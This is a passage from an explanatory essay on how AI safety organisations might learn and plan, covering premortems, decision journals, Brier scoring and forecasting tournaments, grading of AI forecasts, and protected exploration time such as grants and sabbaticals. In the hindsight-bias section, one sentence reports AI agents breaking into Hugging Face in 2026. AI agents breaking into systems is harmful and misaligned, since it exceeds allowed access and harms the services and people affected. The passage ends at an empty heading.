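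The largest set of studies on this point is discouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports a pilot and three preregistered studies, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine an outcome.

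The premortem reduced overconfidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failing tended to blame luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and gave less weight to their own skill and effort. They were also no more likely than the others to try to improve their results, for example by researching the question or changing a prediction.

Some of the blame may have been fair, since nobody at home can prevent a basketball player's injury. Gandhi and colleagues also studied people working on their own predictions and goals, whereas Klein's procedure expects a manager to revise the plan at the end. Even so, a team can easily make the same mistake. If the five evaluators write "the developer gave us access late" and move on, they have blamed someone in advance and changed nothing. They need to ask what they could have agreed with the developer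 beforehand. The Savannah River practice of writing a response under every risk is a simple way to make sure somebody asks this.

### Better plans and fewer mistakes

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing the quality of the reasons. In the experiment, which Collins describes, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. The researchers trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming, then gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes.

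The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which problems had surprised the original planners. A panel of senior academics judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and suggested more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the problems that had surprised the original planners.

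This is encouraging, but there could only have been about twenty teams. Brainstorming is also an easy method to beat, because groups that brainstorm out loud generally come up with fewer different ideas than the same number of people working alone. Some of the premortem's advantage may therefore come from having people write before they talk, which a team could do without imagining any failure.

Comparisons with a stronger alternative have given mixed results. In one experiment, 72 people examined their own group's plan by holding a premortem or by imagining the worst case, and the number of reasons and solutions they produced did not clearly differ between the two methods. In another, 82 people examined an unfamiliar plan, and those who held a premortem produced more reasons.

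*Premortem light* (2016) describes the test most relevant to work under time pressure. In it, 48 student officer cadets in the United States worked in small teams to complete six unfamiliar field challenges. They used a short premortem before half of the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan before the rest. The paper reports that with the premortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors. They took no longer to complete the course as a whole.

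The teams in this trial carried out their plans, so the result reflects what they did as well as what they said. Each team used both methods, so the difference can't come from one method having the better teams. But the challenges were short, and the cadets saw the results almost immediately. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on projects that last for months, where an organisation would have to remember the premortem long after holding it.

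### Imagining certainty and permission to criticise

A premortem might work because people explain an event more fully when they treat it as certain. It might also work because the leader has given everyone permission to criticise. The leader has asked them to imagine that the project failed and to explain why, so an employee who names a weakness looks helpful instead of disloyal.

The 1989 experiment supports the idea about certainty, at least for the number of reasons. So does the lockdown study, in which students who listed only a plan's drawbacks lost about half as much confidence as those who imagined it had failed. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) complicate this in *Premortem*. They asked 53 students to judge a plan involving a security breach at their university. Some imagined the plan had failed, some imagined it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task.

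Imagining failure lowered confidence more than the other two conditions did (d = 0.81). Students who imagined an equally certain success did not differ from those who did the unrelated task, so certainty alone does not seem to be enough to lower confidence. Another possible explanation is that students told to imagine a catastrophic failure may guess that the researcher expects a lower rating afterwards.

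Good evidence about permission is harder to find. Keysor and colleagues ran a second experiment with 43 students and found that premortems done alone and in groups had similar effects on confidence. A person working alone needs nobody's permission to criticise, so permission can't be necessary for that effect. But even in a group, students judging a hypothetical plan have little to fear from one another. The engineers in the torpedo experiment were in randomly assigned teams and presumably had no stake in defending the plan.

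So the case for permission depends mostly on stories like the one about the silent team member and the laptops. McDermott (2023) tells another, about a class on premortems that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda and asked if they had questions or comments about it. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events. The participants had chosen to attend a class on criticising plans, and the plan was a workshop agenda, so they had much less at stake than airline crews who keep quiet.

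A fair test of whether premortems work by giving people permission to criticise would use teams whose members work together and have a boss. Half of the teams would hold a premortem, and the other half would fill in an anonymous form asking what might go wrong. If the form worked as well, managers could skip imagining a disaster and concentrate on making criticism safe.

A premortem can give people permission to voice a worry they have been keeping to themselves, but somebody still has to act on it. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing had spoken up before the shuttle was lost, and the captain of flight 173 had heard that fuel was low before the plane crashed.

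### Letting a language model write the list

A language model can write fifty reasons for failure in a minute, without the career risk that staff may face in criticising a plan. In a qualitative case study, *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with a list from GPT-4, as a first step towards using people and AI together. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and no trial seems to have tested whether a premortem from a current model improves a team's plans or results.

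Researchers have also used premortems in prompts for models that make forecasts. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) combined a premortem with imagining different scenarios, which would make it difficult to tell what the premortem contributed. Another, in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), improves on the original idea by having the model imagine first that the consensus forecast proved far too high, and then that it proved far too low. Teams could copy this. The evaluators, for example, might ask how their report could have missed a dangerous ability, and then how it could have raised a false alarm. Asking only the first question would push them towards more alarming reports.

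A model can only use the information people give it. A capable model's list might well have included the risk that an algorithm would be slow on old laptops, but it would not have included a shortcut the developers were keeping quiet about. If everyone reads the model's list first, they may also all start from the same ideas. It seems sensible for people to write their own lists before checking the model's for anything they missed.

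In a related exercise, a staff member at BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, spent more than 100 hours in a month thinking about strategy for the field, partly by breaking risks down into scenarios and steps. About five risks led to roughly 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of ways to intervene. Language models could do a reasonable first pass, but the process tended to produce small fixes rather than larger changes, and combining the fixes into a strategy was extremely difficult. A team that gets three hundred reasons for failure from a model will have the same problem, because finding more reasons now takes very little effort and most of the work is in choosing among them.

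### Premortems in AI safety

Most of the public premortems in and around AI safety are informal exercises on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use. In one thread, a participant considered how longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority, might turn out to have been a mistake. They gave a 10% chance that the philosophy was wrong, a 10% chance that it would have been better to invest money for later, a 25% chance that it would have been better to build up the movement, and a 20% chance that it would have been better to help poor countries and animals now.

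Another reader pointed out that these figures added up to only 65%, and asked whether the participant had assumed that longtermism had failed. The participant had not, and also noted that some of the possibilities overlapped, so adding them up was not quite right. If the failure is certain, the reasons have to account for all of it, so the missing 35% should have prompted a search for other reasons. People can easily slip back from asking what did go wrong to asking what might, even in a discussion they call a premortem.

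Another writer on the forum proposed a premortem on how work in AI alignment and governance could accidentally make catastrophe more likely. In one example, companies cannot sell a robot cleaner until researchers have taught it not to wreck the house, so they have a good reason to pay for alignment research. But once the cleaner is safe enough to sell, a company may spend the profits on more powerful AI that is much harder to align. This is a serious objection to some safety research, and a team would find it awkward to raise about its own project. However, the post was mainly a proposal for further research and did not examine one organisation's plan in detail.

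The premortem doesn't seem to be a standard part of planning in the field. BlueDot's notes list eleven methods for developing a strategy. They include several kinds of risk analysis and working backwards from an imagined success, but none starts by imagining that the plan has failed. *Have we already lost?*, from 2026, looks back at the assumptions behind the field's 2024 plan, including the hope that AI would help solve the technical problems. According to the article, people had put the least effort into working out how to turn that help into solutions, and many hoped to "wing it". A premortem in 2024 might have exposed this gap while there was more time to address it.

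No AI safety organisation appears to have published a premortem on its own plan, or an account of what one led it to change. Some may well hold them privately, as parts of the American defence establishment have. Paul Van Riper, the general who sank the simulated fleet in 2002, introduced the technique to Jim Miller, who led an outside red team for the Pentagon. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) report in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* that, in about two dozen reviews, the team always learned something new from a premortem.

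They kept no written record because they thought a premortem could backfire in several ways. Opponents of a strategy inside the government could use the list of reasons it might fail against it, or someone could leak the list to the press or Congress. Participants might also water down the plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk. AI safety organisations have similar worries. An evaluator that published "we failed because we were too afraid of losing access" might alarm its funders and annoy the companies it tests.

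Secrecy also has drawbacks. Without a written list, a team can't check it halfway through the project or find out afterwards whether anyone foresaw what went wrong. A private list would solve that, but outsiders would still learn nothing. To inform them, the writer who proposed the premortem on alignment work also suggested that auditors interview staff in confidence and publish five short answers about each project, including whether the organisation had a process for managing accidental harm and whether it had ever cut back a project as a result.

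## Scoring one's own forecasts: the Good Judgment Project and decision journals

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. If a team asked its members after a failure what they had expected, their answers would therefore be unreliable. The main protection is to write forecasts down beforehand.

### What people remember predicting

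The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some knew nothing about the result. Fischhoff told the others that one of the four had happened, which was usually untrue.

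In one group of students, those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several stories, and the probability rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who believed the British had won also gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats.

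Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When students tried to answer as if they didn't know it, the probabilities still rose by 9.2 points. Fischhoff also describes an earlier study of how people remember their predictions. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

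People can easily confuse hindsight bias with learning from experience. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish the two by how people use an outcome. Using it to make the next decision is sensible, but using it to judge what somebody should have known earlier is a mistake. For example, the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff saw on 27 June 2026 looks much more alarming to anyone who knows that agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

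Roese and Vohs also distinguish misremembering a forecast from believing that the outcome was inevitable. A written forecast corrects the memory, but someone can reread their own "60%" and still feel that the result was bound to happen. Thinking of other explanations for the outcome reduces hindsight bias, so recording the reasons as well as the number is useful.

### What goes into a decision journal

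A decision journal is a dated record of decisions, which people write before they know the results. The five evaluators from the premortem might make an entry like this when a developer offers them another model (the details are again invented):

- Choice: evaluate the model in March, with two weeks of access.
- Other options: hold out for four weeks, or skip this model and improve the hardest test.
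- Reasons: the developer will release the model in April anyway, and a short evaluation is better than none.
- Probabilities: 80% that access starts on time, 60% that the team finishes all four tests before the release, and 30% that the developer changes anything because of the report.
- Review date: 1 June.

The last probability matters most, because a rushed evaluation is of little use if nobody acts on it. Without the entry, the team would probably spend the June review discussing whether the report was on time. If the team recorded a 20% chance of late access, the entry also makes it harder to call the choice foolish just because access came late.

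A journal entry takes perhaps ten minutes to write. Fischhoff's experiments are a good reason to write one, but they did not test whether keeping a journal improves later decisions. The evidence on probability forecasts is much better, because researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of them.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

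Suppose a team gives ten events a 90% chance each, and seven of them happen. Its score is

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25

If the team had said 70% each time, its score would have been

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

Someone who forecasts 50% for every question also scores 0.25, so the overconfident team did no better than a person with no idea. Nearly all of the team's score comes from its three misses, because squaring the errors gives confident mistakes much more weight.

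More generally, if a forecaster gives a set of events the same probability q and a fraction p of them happen, then

Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

For the team that said 90%, this is 0.21 + 0.04. The 0.04 comes from poor calibration, a mismatch between the stated probability and how often the events happened. Forecasters can expect their best score, which is the lowest, when they state the probability they really believe.

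Calibration can't reduce the 0.21, so the team would have to get better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, an ability forecasters call resolution. If it had given 80% to the seven events that happened and 40% to the three that didn't, it would have scored 0.076.

Some studies use a scale from 0 to 2 because they also add the squared gap for the event not happening. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so always saying 50% scores 0.5.

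### The tournament

US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Partly in response, they created a research agency, IARPA, which held a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Research groups from five universities competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012.

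Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, call this kind of competition a level playing field because the same forecast gets the same score, whatever the forecaster's reputation. Their own group, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in both of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that the group ran as part of the tournament.

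The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The project randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training, each lasting about 45 minutes, or to none. The more effective kind, on probability, taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, to join a team of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked. Payment did not depend on accuracy, though a leaderboard showed the best scores.

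After the first year, the project put the top 60 forecasters, about 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. These are average scores from the second year, on the 0 to 2 scale, by when people made the forecast:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
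| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the error of people working alone by about 8%, and training and teamwork together lowered it by about 28%. The effect of training is modest and doesn't show up everywhere in the table, but it is worthwhile for 45 minutes of training. The effect may also be larger than the table shows, because some people in the groups without training had taken the course on scenarios the year before.

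The benefit of teams is more surprising, since discussion tends to make people's errors more alike. The way these teams worked limited that problem. Members talked on a website, but each entered their own forecast, and the site did not systematically display the others' forecasts. They had also learned how to criticise each other constructively. They probably gave one another more useful news and arguments than they would have in a meeting with a boss.

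The superforecasters' success is harder to explain. They did not fall back towards the average in the second year, so they weren't merely lucky in the first. However, the project put them all into elite teams, so nobody knows how they would have done in ordinary ones. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. More accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

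### Small, frequent updates

How often people changed their forecasts also predicted accuracy. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from all four years of the project. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones made rare, large changes or entered the same number again.

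The tournament averaged scores over every day that a question was open, so moving early in the right direction improved a forecaster's score. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. Someone who says 50% throughout scores 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better. Someone who starts at 50% and adds ten points every 20 days scores 0.11. If the evidence had been misleading and the event had not happened, the second person would have scored 0.51.

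People who update often may be more accurate because they are keener or better informed. In Scientific American, the researchers describe an experiment that helps a little to rule this out. They gave about half of the forecasters, randomly chosen, an hour of training, and those forecasters then made smaller, more frequent updates and were more accurate. But the training might have improved accuracy in some other way. Mellers and colleagues found that training and teamwork still helped after they allowed for how many forecasts people made, so frequent updating can't be the whole explanation.

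The practical advice for a decision journal is to review the probabilities every few weeks and add new, dated ones without deleting the old ones.

### Ten forecasts a year

The tournament had hundreds of questions, but a small organisation might settle only ten forecasts a year. If it gives each of them about a 70% chance and is perfectly calibrated, the standard error of the share that comes true is

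√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points. In roughly 15% of years, five or fewer of the ten would come true and the organisation would look badly overconfident. In another 15%, nine or ten would come true and it would look too timid. Reducing the uncertainty to five points would take 84 forecasts, or more than eight years.

This also assumes that the forecasts are independent. Ten forecasts about AI may all be wrong for the same reason, such as models improving faster than anyone expected. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the uncertainty doubles to about 28 points. One year's score is therefore almost useless for judging whether an organisation understands its situation, though the individual misses may still be worth discussing.

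Forecasts on the largest questions are even harder to score, because the answers come late or never. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but learned little. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, and the information needed to check a precise one could be hard to find.

Strategic questions are also usually conditional. An organisation may want to forecast what will happen if it publishes a finding and if it doesn't, but it can only do one, so it never learns whether the other forecast was right. AI doesn't yet solve this problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, so a team can easily get a second opinion on much of its journal. But about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse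 on conditional questions, and experts still thought they were worse than top superforecasters at these.

### Forecasting what is easy to score

The usual solution is to forecast proxies, events that will happen sooner and provide evidence on the larger question. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting very powerful AI by early 2027, but says it would have been better if the company had been more precise and had also predicted what would happen along the way. It then defines the prediction precisely enough to be falsifiable and gives it about a 6% chance. A few intermediate predictions would have let readers start checking well before 2027.

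The danger is that people will forecast whatever is easiest to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's survey forecasts for 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts for some other tests were also close. But the forecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

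Someone who had forecast only test scores would have looked very well informed. Epoch AI points out that the tests use tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike real AI research, and that forecasters had better data on test scores than on effects in the world. An organisation can partly protect itself by writing down the important question first, then noting how much each proxy would change the organisation's answer. If no result would change the answer much, the proxy isn't worth forecasting. The important forecast should stay in the journal even if nobody can ever score it, because colleagues can still dispute the estimate.

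### A funder checks its grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has one of the longest forecasting records of any AI safety funder. Its *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016. Staff who recommend a grant write up their case and their reservations, and can add predictions with a probability and a date, which makes the write-up close to a decision journal. One typical prediction gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant.

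Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the results for the whole organisation, which also funds work on subjects such as animal welfare. Staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217 on the 0 to 1 scale, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always predicting 50%. Untrained forecasters in the first year of the tournament scored about 0.21 on the same scale, though on very different questions.

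Calibration was good overall, except that only slightly more than half of the predictions staff made with more than 90% confidence came true. There were only eight of these, but well-calibrated people would rarely miss so many. Resolution was poor, probably because staff spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. Prieto wasn't sure that spending longer would be worth it, since staff had plenty of other work and calibration alone is quite useful. This seems right for an organisation short of time, because learning that "almost certain" means something like 60% takes very little effort and could prevent some bad plans.

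Prieto describes several weaknesses in the record. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have chosen easy events or been generous in doubtful cases. Predictions about the distant future were as accurate as those about the near future, but this may only mean that staff avoided the hardest long-range questions. Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, 487 had no score yet. Staff make predictions as part of getting a grant approved but can postpone scoring them, and many of the 487 were unscored because staff waited until the grant came up for renewal.

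Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make predictions, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer study of their accuracy. In March 2026 it ended its separate forecasting fund, though other funds still make some grants in the area.

GiveWell, a charity funder outside AI safety, ran into similar problems. According to its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), it had results for 198 of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. It was slightly too optimistic about things it considered likely, and it often expected work to finish sooner than it did. Some forecasts concerned its own future analyses, which it hadn't done when the forecasts came due.

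### Grading predictions about AI

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, published a scenario called AI 2027 in 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario included numerical predictions with dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked these in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

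The results were mixed. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on a test of fixing software by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI could complete was 104% of the expected pace by one measure and 66% by another, because the original version of a graph contained an error.

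The overall grade also depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the numbers. A simple average of all 15 predictions gave 75%, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. Their reason was sensible, and they disclosed both figures and used the less flattering one. Still, they were grading their own work. An organisation that does this can avoid doubt about its method by deciding how to combine the scores when it makes the forecasts.

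In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the estimate to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, puts it at 70% to 90%. It also lists some clear misses, such as the prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. The group dropped some old predictions from this round, which makes the two grades harder to compare.

Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, scores his own forecasts and other people's. He had expected AI to reach 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and he called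 his estimate "woefully off". Superforecasters underestimated progress even more than AI experts did, so their skill in the tournament did not carry over well to this subject.

Todd also worked out why he had been wrong. He had assumed that progress would fall back halfway towards an older, slower trend, and he had misread how scores rise on a test when models improve steadily. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found that his later forecasts were more accurate. Scoring forecasts is meant to produce this kind of improvement, though the evidence here is one person's judgment of a few forecasts.

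### From forecasts to decisions

Grading has changed some forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. It listed the grading among several reasons, because even at 65% of the scenario's speed such AI would arrive in 2028. In August the grading moved his forecast forward by one more month.

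Scoring forecasts has also changed how some organisations make them. Open Philanthropy gave its staff charts of their own calibration, and GiveWell planned training and a yearly review. But no AI safety organisation appears to have published an example of a grant, project or strategy it changed because of its forecasting record. Some may have made such changes without publishing them, and a record can improve later decisions even if no one can identify which ones.

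One difficulty is that the evidence builds up slowly. The evaluators gave a 30% chance that the developer would change something because of their report. If three reports in a row change nothing, they have learned little, since that would happen about a third of the time even if 30% were correct. Eight in a row would happen only about 6% of the time, which would give them a strong reason to stop rushing out short evaluations, but at four models a year, eight reports would take two years. They could learn much sooner by asking the developer what it did with the first report.

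## Protected exploration time: long grants, free hours and sabbaticals in research

If the evaluators learned that developers ignore their reports, they would need a better way to influence a release. They might have to invent a new kind of test, and most of their ideas for one would probably fail. No developer would be expecting that work by a particular date, so the evaluators would put it off to finish work that has a deadline.

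March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described why organisations need both exploration and exploitation. Exploration is the search for new possibilities, and includes experiment, play and taking risks. Exploitation is making better use of what an organisation already knows. An organisation that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and no particular skill, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a method that is decent but far from the best.

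Exploration is at a disadvantage in getting people and money because its returns are less certain, arrive later and often benefit another part of the organisation. Practice at a familiar task pays off quickly, which encourages more practice. An organisation can become so good at an inferior method that a better one it has barely practised always looks worse. *The myopia of learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes a tendency to overlook distant times, distant places and failures. This happens even in calm organisations, but a deadline makes distant benefits even easier to ignore.

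March also simulated an organisation of 50 people who adopted its official beliefs while it updated those beliefs from the people who knew more. When people adopted the official beliefs quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less than when they adopted them slowly, because everyone soon agreed and it could learn only from members who disagreed with it. The simulation shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It is still a reason to worry about a busy team whose new recruits share all its opinions within a month.

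### Howard Hughes investigators

The best evidence that longer and freer funding changes research comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private charity, with similar scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder.

A Hughes appointment lasted five years, and the institute usually renewed it at least once. It supported a person instead of a project, so a biologist whose idea failed in the first year could start on something else. The first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who failed a review got two more years of declining support. An ordinary NIH grant paid for three to five years of work on a project whose aims the scientist had set out beforehand. A scientist with little to show at the end could expect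 to lose the funding.

Because Hughes investigators are an unusual group, the economists compared 73 of them, appointed in the mid-1990s, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, rather than with average NIH grantees. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records made a Hughes appointment seem likely. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that they would not count it as a gain if a Hughes scientist had always published more than the others.

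The Hughes investigator programme appeared to raise the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also moved into new subjects more. But they published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, allowing for their age, than the investigator's least cited work from before the appointment.

The institute's researchers had more hits and more flops, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks. If the institute had merely picked people about to do brilliant work, those people should have had more hits and fewer flops. This is only moderate evidence, because flops rose about as fast as total output. The share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that were hits rose by roughly 40%.

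Selection could still explain some of the gain. The institute's reviewers may have noticed promise that didn't show in a publication record, such as an experiment that was just starting to work. Hughes investigators also got more money, and the institute's famous name attracts good students and perhaps citations. The study is good evidence for the program as a whole, but it can't show how much of the effect came from freedom and patience. The scientists were also among the best of their generation, and a less able group might do less with the same freedom.

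### Paying people to explore

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning people to different terms. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager explained how to make a good profit in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different lemonade, so anyone who moved there without changing the recipe would do worse at first.

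Some participants got a fixed wage, some got half of all their profits, and some got half of their profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failures did not reduce their pay. Two more groups had this last arrangement, but the game would end if they earned too little in the first ten rounds. One of these groups would receive compensation if that happened.

| Pay | Rounds away from the business district, first ten | Ended at the school |
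|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of ending early | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with the threat and compensation | 59% | 65% |

(The last two figures for the school leave out people whose game ended early.)

The people on a fixed wage could also fail without losing pay, but they had less reason to care, spent less time on each decision and were less likely to keep notes. Those who were paid only for the later rounds worked hard from the start, even though the early rounds were unpaid, and they earned the highest average profits for the stand.

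The threat was harmful mainly because it discouraged people from trying. They could avoid the threat by following the old manager's advice, and many did. A nonprofit that depends on one-year grants may face similar pressure, because its safest way to get a grant renewed is to do another project like the last one.

However, the economists had designed the game so that exploring was the better strategy, so the experiment shows which terms lead people to explore but can't show how often exploring is the right choice in real research. Sessions lasted only about an hour, and people earned $24 on average. Researchers in China and Singapore have registered a repeat of the first three conditions in the AEA RCT Registry (*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*). It was due to end in April 2026, but its results do not seem to be public.

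### Free hours at 3M and Google

Some companies reserve time for exploration within ordinary jobs. The American manufacturer 3M has for decades let technical staff spend about 15% of their time on their own ideas, and this rule deserves part of the credit it usually gets for the Post-it note. Spencer Silver, a 3M chemist, discovered the note's weak adhesive in 1968 during assigned research, then spent years looking for a use for it inside the company. Another employee, Art Fry, wanted a bookmark that would stay in his hymnal, and he used his 15% time to develop one with the adhesive. Without the rule, Fry might have had to drop the idea.

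Google's founders described a similar policy in their 2004 letter to future shareholders. They encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company, and named Google News as one result. People often credit the policy with Gmail too, but its creator, Paul Buchheit, has said that Google assigned him to build an email service.

It is also unclear how many employees had a free day each week. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, later called it "120% time" because people did it on top of their normal work. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel department, wrote that use of the policy rose and fell over the years, and thought the idea mattered more than the exact hours.

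Neither company appears to have compared similar teams with and without the rule. The famous products show that free time can produce something valuable, but a company with thousands of engineers would have some successes under almost any policy. Mayer's remark is probably more useful evidence for a hurried organisation. Unless some regular work is removed, staff given a free day will have to explore in their own time, such as at weekends.

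### Sabbaticals

A sabbatical protects the time better, because the person is not there to take on regular work. In a study published in 2010, Oranit Davidson, Dov Eden and colleagues matched 129 academics taking a sabbatical with 129 similar colleagues who stayed at work, drawing on universities in Israel, New Zealand and the United States. They surveyed both groups before, during and after the leave.

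Wellbeing rose among the academics on sabbatical and did not change among their colleagues. The gains were larger for people who detached from their usual work, had more control over how they spent the leave or went abroad. Universities decide who gets a sabbatical and when, so matching can't remove every difference between the groups. But surveying the same people three times makes the result fairly convincing.

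The study mainly measured how people felt, and it doesn't show that they came back with better ideas. Given the strain that Greenberg's survey found, a rest may well be worth paying for, but it won't necessarily lead to new research. The results on detachment suggest that people should spend the time away from work, and someone who does that for three months isn't exploring a new research agenda.

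### Leaves and fellowships in AI safety

Public accounts of sabbaticals in AI safety are scarce. One of the clearest examples of exploratory leave is Holden Karnofsky's. In early 2023, while co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, he announced a leave of about three months, possibly longer, to explore working directly on AI safety. He gave up the job later that year without returning to it, concentrated on AI strategy, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

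The leave seems to have helped one person make a large change, and a co-founder can arrange leave more freely than most employees can. Somebody else also had to run the organisation, which his co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, could do. A six-person nonprofit would find such an absence harder to cover, especially if only one of the six knows how to run its main test.

Funders have given students longer periods. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, which began in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships both supported doctoral students for up to five years. That is as long as a Hughes appointment, although doctoral students must also satisfy a supervisor and write a thesis.

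Many newer fellowships last only a few months and give each researcher a mentor and a project. They can produce useful work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that one project in Anthropic's fellowship programme improved a tool for reading the concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. Improving an existing tool is a sensible choice for a short fellowship, but a newcomer with a few months to impress a future employer has little reason to try something that will probably fail.

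*Circuits Updates* makes exploration a little easier, because a researcher who spends two weeks on an odd question can publish something at the end of it. Anthropic's interpretability team uses the series to publish preliminary findings, including minor ones it never expects to turn into a paper, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

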